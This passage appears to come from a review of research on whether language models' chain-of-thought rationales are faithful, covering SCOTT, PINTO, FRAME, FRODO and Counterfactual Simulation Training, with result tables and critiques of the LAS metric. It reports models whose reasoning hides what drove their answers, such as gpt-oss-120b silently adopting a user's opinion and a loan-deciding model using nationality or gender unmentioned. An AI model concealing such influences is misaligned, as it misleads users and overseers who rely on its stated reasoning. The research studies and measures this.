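| Accuracy / LAS | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
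|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX alone, prompted | 38.4 / 11.7 | 55.3 / 1.1 | 67.7 / 7.6 | 32.6 / 32.0 |
| Human rationales | 75.7 / 8.7 | 63.6 / 3.4 | 81.4 / 14.0 | 68.6 / 43.8 |
| Greedy | 75.2 / 10.6 | 61.5 / 19.4 | 79.9 / 16.2 | 65.0 / 41.4 |
| Contrast with empty string | 74.9 / 13.2 | 61.4 / 22.4 | 79.5 / 17.3 | 62.1 / 42.6 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | 75.3 / 16.0 | 60.6 / 20.8 | 80.2 / 17.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 |
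| Greedy, counterfactual | 75.0 / 15.2 | 60.7 / 25.6 | 79.7 / 16.0 | 63.7 / 39.9 |
| Empty string, counterfactual | 74.9 / 17.7 | 61.5 / 28.5 | 79.3 / 18.4 | 63.0 / 46.6 |
| Wrong answer, counterfactual | 75.4 / 17.9 | 60.8 / 29.4 | 78.5 / 21.9 | 63.5 / 45.3 |

The full method, in the last two rows, has the highest LAS on every dataset. Counterfactual training raised LAS in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions involve greedy rationales. This makes sense if greedy decoding often failed to produce a rationale that led to the wrong answer, since the student would then have had no such rationale to follow.

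The first row's scores, including LAS, match the PINTO paper's on all three datasets that the papers share, although the papers describe different simulators and formulas. Wang and colleagues may have reused the old scores. If so, that row's LAS isn't comparable with the LAS in the other rows.

Wang and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable, which is true on CommonsenseQA. On the other datasets, the student trained on human rationales scored higher than the student in the last row, by 2.8 points on StrategyQA, 2.9 on CREAK and 5.1 on QASC. They regard this lead as suspicious and think human rationales support the answers less well, so the student learns to answer independently of them and exploits shortcuts. But poor support can't be the whole explanation, because on CommonsenseQA human rationales supported the answers better than greedy ones did, and the student trained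 on them still had the lower LAS.

The paper has no student trained on answers alone, so it can't show whether learning to write rationales helped or hurt accuracy. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. Ren co-authored that paper too, but its main goal was accuracy. GPT-3 wrote 30 rationales for each training question without seeing the right answer, and the researchers discarded those that ended in a wrong one. A 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on the rest scored 67.0% on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, compared with 63.0% and 60.2% when trained on answers alone.

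Li and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare rationales for coherence, fluency and how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. The crowdworkers preferred the trained student's rationales to the untrained model's in 59% of cases, and had no clear preference between the student's and GPT-3's. These ratings measure plausibility, and Li and colleagues warn that the answer may not come from the process the rationale describes. They saw many promising rationales followed by a wrong answer in the last few tokens. SCOTT's second loss is meant to reduce this kind of mismatch between rationale and answer.

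Wang and colleagues also trained students of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS, and SCOTT had higher LAS than greedy distillation at each size. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at answering without the rationale. LAS could also have fallen because more accurate students are easier to predict from the question alone. A rationale would then help the simulator less, however much the student relies on it.

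### Editing the rationales

Wang and colleagues also tested reliance directly, by damaging and improving the students' rationales on CommonsenseQA and CREAK. To damage a rationale, they replaced 50% of its tokens with random ones. For the improved version, they used rationales that the teacher had written with the right answer in its prompt, or human-written ones for the student trained on those. The changes in accuracy, in points, were as follows:

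| Student | CommonsenseQA, damaged | CommonsenseQA, improved | CREAK, damaged | CREAK, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | −1.1 | +22.8 | −2.5 | +11.8 |
| Greedy | −12.3 | +23.7 | −7.7 | +15.2 |
| Contrast with empty string | −28.0 | +24.4 | −6.4 | +17.6 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | −21.3 | +24.2 | −9.9 | +18.6 |
| Greedy, counterfactual | −54.4 | +23.8 | −11.2 | +14.9 |
| Empty string, counterfactual | −57.9 | +24.5 | −16.7 | +17.9 |
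| Wrong answer, counterfactual | −61.0 | +24.6 | −17.4 | +20.1 |

The damage test is the best evidence that counterfactual training works. With greedy rationales on CommonsenseQA, damaging the rationales lowered accuracy by 12.3 points without counterfactual training and by 54.4 points with it. The test used factual mode, so the student had learned to rely on rationales even without the [Counterfactual] keyword. PINTO lost only 2.62 points in its own stress test, though that test used intact rationales from other questions. Counterfactual training had a smaller effect on CREAK. Guessing gets half of CREAK's true-or-false claims right, which limits the possible loss, but a student that had learned to reverse its answers under [Counterfactual] would also show a smaller effect there.

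The largest loss leaves the student with 14.4% on CommonsenseQA, which is odd because guessing should score about 20%. The student writes its answer as free text, and the released code accepts only an exact match with the right choice, so some of the failures may be answers that weren't among the five choices. Others may occur because the student no longer defaults to the obvious answer. Either way, the student has become fragile, whereas a person given a half-garbled explanation would go back to the question.

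The improvement test is weaker evidence because the teacher had the right answer when it wrote the rationales. Its StrategyQA rationales often end by stating the conclusion, as in "Thus, Sam Harris does not worship Shiva", so a student could copy the answer and ignore the reasoning before it. The gains may come more from this copying than from the use of better reasoning. Removing the sentences that state the answer would have separated the two effects. On CommonsenseQA, every student scored between 98.5% and 100% with the supplied rationales, so the small differences in gain mostly reflect the students' starting scores.

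The student trained on human rationales seems to follow a rationale that points clearly to an answer and to rely on the question when the rationale is garbled. Wang and colleagues conclude from its 1.1-point loss that it largely ignores rationales, but the supplied rationales raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 98.5%, which couldn't happen if it ignored them.

The limitations listed in the award-winning paper are mostly about the extra work the method requires. Contrastive decoding runs the teacher twice for every token, and counterfactual training needs a second set of rationales. Wang and colleagues add that they aimed for faithfulness, not higher accuracy. Their ethics statement warns that the student may inherit the teacher's social biases, but says that faithful rationales make its predictions accountable. Relying on a rationale doesn't guarantee accountability, because a biased student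 could write and follow an argument that leaves the bias out, as the model that took the professor's hint did.

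## Whether the tests show that reasoning is faithful

Much of the evidence for PINTO and SCOTT consists of LAS scores. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) examined how reliable simulator-based metrics like LAS are. Aaron Chan and Xiang Ren, who also co-wrote PINTO, worked on *FRAME* with researchers at Meta a few months before PINTO appeared.

Checking a metric of this kind is hard because nobody knows what score a given rationale deserves. Chan and colleagues therefore used a rationale that is certain to agree with the model's answer, namely the answer itself. If the model picks "blotter", this reference rationale is just the word "blotter". They argued that a good metric should satisfy three axioms:

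- The reference rationale gets a higher score than any other rationale.
- The score stays about the same when the wording of the reference rationale changes, and moves a lot when its meaning changes.
- The score of the reference rationale doesn't depend on how accurate the model is, because "blotter" reveals a wrong answer as fully as a right one.

Chan and colleagues tested four metrics on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. Three used simulators pretrained on large amounts of general text, and none of these satisfied all three axioms. The fourth, which they designed, used a simulator that started from random parameters and learned only from the tested model's answers. The table compares this metric on e-SNLI with the pretrained-simulator metric that most resembles LAS.

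| e-SNLI | LAS-like, pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference rationale | 9.10 | 54.77 |
| Change in score when its meaning changes | 5.23 | 40.83 |
| Gap in score between right and wrong predictions | 32.97 | 1.85 |

The pretrained simulator could predict most of the model's answers from the question, so even telling it the answer added only nine points. This probably also explains the large gap in the last row. The rationale adds little when the model is right, because a simulator that knows the task has usually guessed the answer already, but it adds a lot when the model is wrong, because that guess fails.

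The first row overstates the advantage of the new metric, because a simulator that knows less leaves more room for any rationale to help. Chan and colleagues got a similar effect with people by shifting every letter one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp" and readers couldn't use what they knew. This raised the reference rationale's score from 51.6 to 71.6. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, the reference rationale scored almost the same on the two model-based metrics, 22.17 and 23.48. But the gap between right and wrong predictions was still 25.47 for the LAS-like metric and only 6.28 for the new one, so the dependence on accuracy is the more serious problem.

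PINTO and SCOTT both later used pretrained simulators. The problem doesn't explain PINTO's result on CommonsenseQA, where it was more accurate than standard training and still had higher LAS, but it does cast doubt on SCOTT's finding that larger students are less faithful. When Chan and colleagues varied only the size of the tested model on five-choice CoS-E, the LAS-like score of the reference rationale had a standard deviation of about a third of its mean, even though the rationale agreed perfectly with the answers at every size.

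Chan and colleagues still thought these metrics carried a useful signal. A rationale that doesn't fit the answer can hardly explain it, so consistency is a prerequisite for faithfulness. Inferring faithfulness from consistency requires two further assumptions, that consistency is informative about how the model reasons and that the simulator reasons in a similar way. The model can't serve as its own simulator, because it would always predict its own answer without the rationale. A simulator with no pretraining may reason even less like the model. A rationale that only repeats the answer, "blotter", also gets the top score but doesn't explain how the model chose it. Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers should move beyond such metrics.

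### Leakage in SCOTT's scores

The reference rationale is an extreme case of leakage. The original LAS formula can't score a set of such rationales, because the non-leaking group would be empty. Wang and colleagues' formula in the SCOTT paper doesn't separate leaking from non-leaking rationales. Their released code has scripts for generating rationales and training students but no separate script for the simulator, so it's unclear whether the published scores include the leakage adjustment.

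This matters because many of the rationales that SCOTT's students learn from end by stating the answer. Suppose a student always ends its rationale that way and then gives the same answer. The simulator can then predict every answer from the last sentence of the rationale. If it could predict 70% of the answers from the questions alone, the student would score 30, even if the rest of its reasoning were absurd.

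On StrategyQA, the full method with wrong-answer contrast scored ten points higher on LAS than ordinary training on greedy rationales. Without the adjustment, the higher score could mean that the student followed its reasoning more closely, or only that it repeated its stated conclusion more reliably. Separate results for rationales that don't give away the answer would help distinguish these two explanations.

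### A hint that passes every test

An example in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) illustrates a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect measure of reliance. A woman ate a donut that her husband was saving, and the model is asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt ends with the user's opinion that the answer is no. Without that line, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers yes. With it, the model answers no, and its chain of thought calls the act minor, possibly rude, but probably not unacceptable. Hase and Potts write that the chain doesn't mention the user's opinion. The output they print does repeat the opinion, but it doesn't acknowledge that the opinion changed the answer.

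If the model does take its answer from this argument, it relies on a rationale that leaves out the real cause, like the model that took the professor's hint. It would pass SCOTT's editing tests, and it would earn a good LAS because the argument would help a simulator predict "no". But readers of the argument would not learn that the model would have answered "yes" if the user had kept quiet.

SCOTT's training doesn't prevent this and might encourage it. The counterfactual loss discourages the student from going straight from the question to the answer, but the student still has to choose an answer for its rationale to support. If the wording of a question suggests "no", the student can write a rationale for "no" and then follow it, so the shortcut still determines the answer through the rationale. Every rationale the student imitates also justifies an answer already chosen, because the teacher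 saw the right answer before writing it.

PINTO avoids part of the problem because GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for every choice, so a hint can't make it write one for only a single choice. A hint in the question could still make one rationale stronger than the others. T5-Base also receives the question, so a hint could directly affect how it scores the choices without appearing in any rationale. PINTO's small losses in the stress test suggest that T5-Base often answers from the question. PINTO therefore protects the rationales from hints better than SCOTT does, but it does less to make the answer depend on them. Neither paper reports a test with planted hints.

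The main reply to this objection is that a rationale is useless for correcting a model unless the answer depends on it. Wang and colleagues describe correction as an important use of faithful rationales in the PINTO paper, and the SCOTT paper makes a similar case for debugging. In the donut example, a person who found the argument weak could replace it and get a different answer, without knowing about the hint. But this corrects only one answer at a time and doesn't reveal the model's habit of agreeing with the user, so the next user with an opinion will get another one-sided argument.

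### FRODO and the causal effect of a rationale

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured reliance in a different way and then trained models with a loss like SCOTT's. To measure reliance, they had GPT-4 make small changes to questions so that different reasoning would apply. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune. In the chain of thought for the original question, the two gods represent different elements, while in the chain for the altered one, both are gods of the sea.

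Let $X_0$ and $R_0$ be the original question and its chain, and $X_1$ and $R_1$ the altered versions. The indirect effect is the accuracy lost when only the chain changes, and the direct effect is the accuracy lost when only the question changes:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathrm{Acc}(X_0, R_0) - \mathrm{Acc}(X_0, R_1)$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = \mathrm{Acc}(X_0, R_0) - \mathrm{Acc}(X_1, R_0)$$

A high indirect effect means that the model relies heavily on the chain. On StrategyQA, it was 40.0 points for GPT-4 and 15.3 for ChatGPT. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, ChatGPT's was higher, at 56.3 points to GPT-4's 21.01. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated the substituted math steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. So a low indirect effect isn't always a fault. If a question is about Vulcan and the substituted chain is about Neptune, the model should ignore the chain. Paul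 and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

Their training method, FRODO, uses two small models, as a pipeline does. One writes the chain. It learns from pairs of chains through direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred texts more probable and rejected ones less so. The rejected chains are either irrelevant or lead to a wrong answer. The other model reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary loss for giving the right answer $y_w$ after a correct chain $r_w$. The second is essentially SCOTT's counterfactual loss, in which the model has to give a wrong answer after a chain $r_l$ that leads there. The third is meant to make the right answer score at least one unit higher with the correct chain than with the counterfactual one:

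$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left[h(x, r_w, y_w) - h(x, r_l, y_w)\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer. If the two scores differ by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and it disappears once the difference reaches 1. (The paper prints a plus sign where this formula has a minus, which would train the model to do the opposite and is presumably a misprint.)

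Paul and colleagues tested the result by giving the trained models counterfactual chains written by GPT-4. QuaRel is a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. The indirect effects were as follows:

| Indirect effect, in points | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
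| FRODO without the third loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

On both sets, removing the counterfactual loss reduced the effect more than removing the third loss did. This supports SCOTT's central idea in a different system, although the differences on QuaRel are small and Paul and colleagues used only three random seeds.

Paul and colleagues' comparison with SCOTT is less informative. With 3-billion-parameter models, they report accuracies of 82.1% on StrategyQA and 75.9% on QASC for FRODO, against 61.5% and 65.0% for SCOTT. The SCOTT figures exactly match the published scores of the student trained on greedy rationales, a baseline SCOTT was meant to improve on. Paul and colleagues seem to have copied them from the wrong row instead of retraining SCOTT. SCOTT's correct figures are slightly lower, so FRODO still ranks higher.

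The teachers also differed, with FRODO learning from GPT-3's rationales and SCOTT from GPT-NeoX's. The GPT-3 rationales came from an earlier project that Ren co-authored. Ordinary training on them already gave 65.1% and 72.0%, so part of FRODO's lead probably comes from its teacher. FRODO also scored higher than SCOTT on LAS for StrategyQA, in a chart by Paul and colleagues that doesn't give exact values. They calculated LAS as the same plain difference used in the SCOTT paper.

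### Training models to disclose

FRODO, like SCOTT, strengthens the link from the rationale to the answer. Neither method checks whether the rationale mentions what influenced it, and Anthropic has pointed out that there is no specific reason a written chain of thought must match the model's true reasoning. Hase and Potts tried to create such a reason with Counterfactual Simulation Training. Peter Hase was also the first author of the paper that introduced LAS, but in the new method the simulator predicts the model's answer to a different question.

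In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question is the same without the cue. The model answers both. A simulator then reads the original question, the model's chain and its answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue. Training rewards chains that lead to a correct prediction. When a chain leads to a wrong one, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to be explicit about the cue's influence, and training makes the original chain less likely. The model can still follow the professor's opinion, but its chain has to include the opinion's influence when it changed the answer and leave it out when it didn't.

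Hase and Potts compare the simulator with another that sees the original answer but not the chain. This largely removes the problem of leakage, because a chain that merely states the answer gives no advantage to the simulator that sees the chain.

Their main score balances two goals. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The score, called the G-mean, is

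$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

If cues changed 20 answers out of 100, a simulator that always predicted that the cue had no effect would be right 80% of the time, but its G-mean would be 0.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, Hase and Potts report that recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. These figures imply a gain of more than 55 points, which is outside the reported range, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The improvement is still very large, and it must come from the chains, because the simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved.

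The gains were much smaller, around 2 points of accuracy, when a language model wrote the changed questions. These might ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than from better chains. On MMLU there was no gain. A further experiment suggests that the gains were smaller because the training works best when the model can tell which influence it needs to explain. Hase and Potts put the cue only in the changed question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it, and it ended up guessing which cue to discuss.

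It also failed for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks one choice as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. Hase and Potts had trained the model on the same four negative cues they tested. It had learned the training examples perfectly but didn't apply what it had learned to new questions.

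Size made no clear difference before training. The 4-billion- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models both had a G-mean of 35% on cues that were not used in training. After training, the smaller model reached 61% and the larger one 70%, though it did not clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter version. These results don't contradict the lower LAS of SCOTT's larger students, because LAS was meant to measure reliance, while Hase and Potts measured disclosure.

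After training, gpt-oss-120b's response to the donut question included the disclosure that was missing before. The model argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its answer to match the user's view. This admission doesn't show that the model relied on what it wrote, because the model might give the same answer if someone deleted it. An editing test like SCOTT's could check that.

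### What recent models leave out

The SNLI result also shows how little a recent reasoning model may disclose without special training. The simulator detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. This is lower than the rates that Barez and colleagues cite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but the experiments used different cues and scoring methods, so the figures don't show which model discloses more.

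*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Harry Mayne and colleagues, is more optimistic. Tests with planted cues check for one particular omission, and an explanation that fails one may still be informative in other ways. Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much a model's explanations of itself help an observer predict its behavior on related questions, and they conclude that the explanations do help. They also quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

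Planted cues differ from the shortcuts that worried Wang and colleagues, because a cue is in the prompt, where the model can point to it, while a shortcut is a habit the model picked up in training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a research post whose authors call the work incomplete, comes closer to testing such a shortcut. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to decide loan applications by a single attribute, for example by approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned either as a factor.
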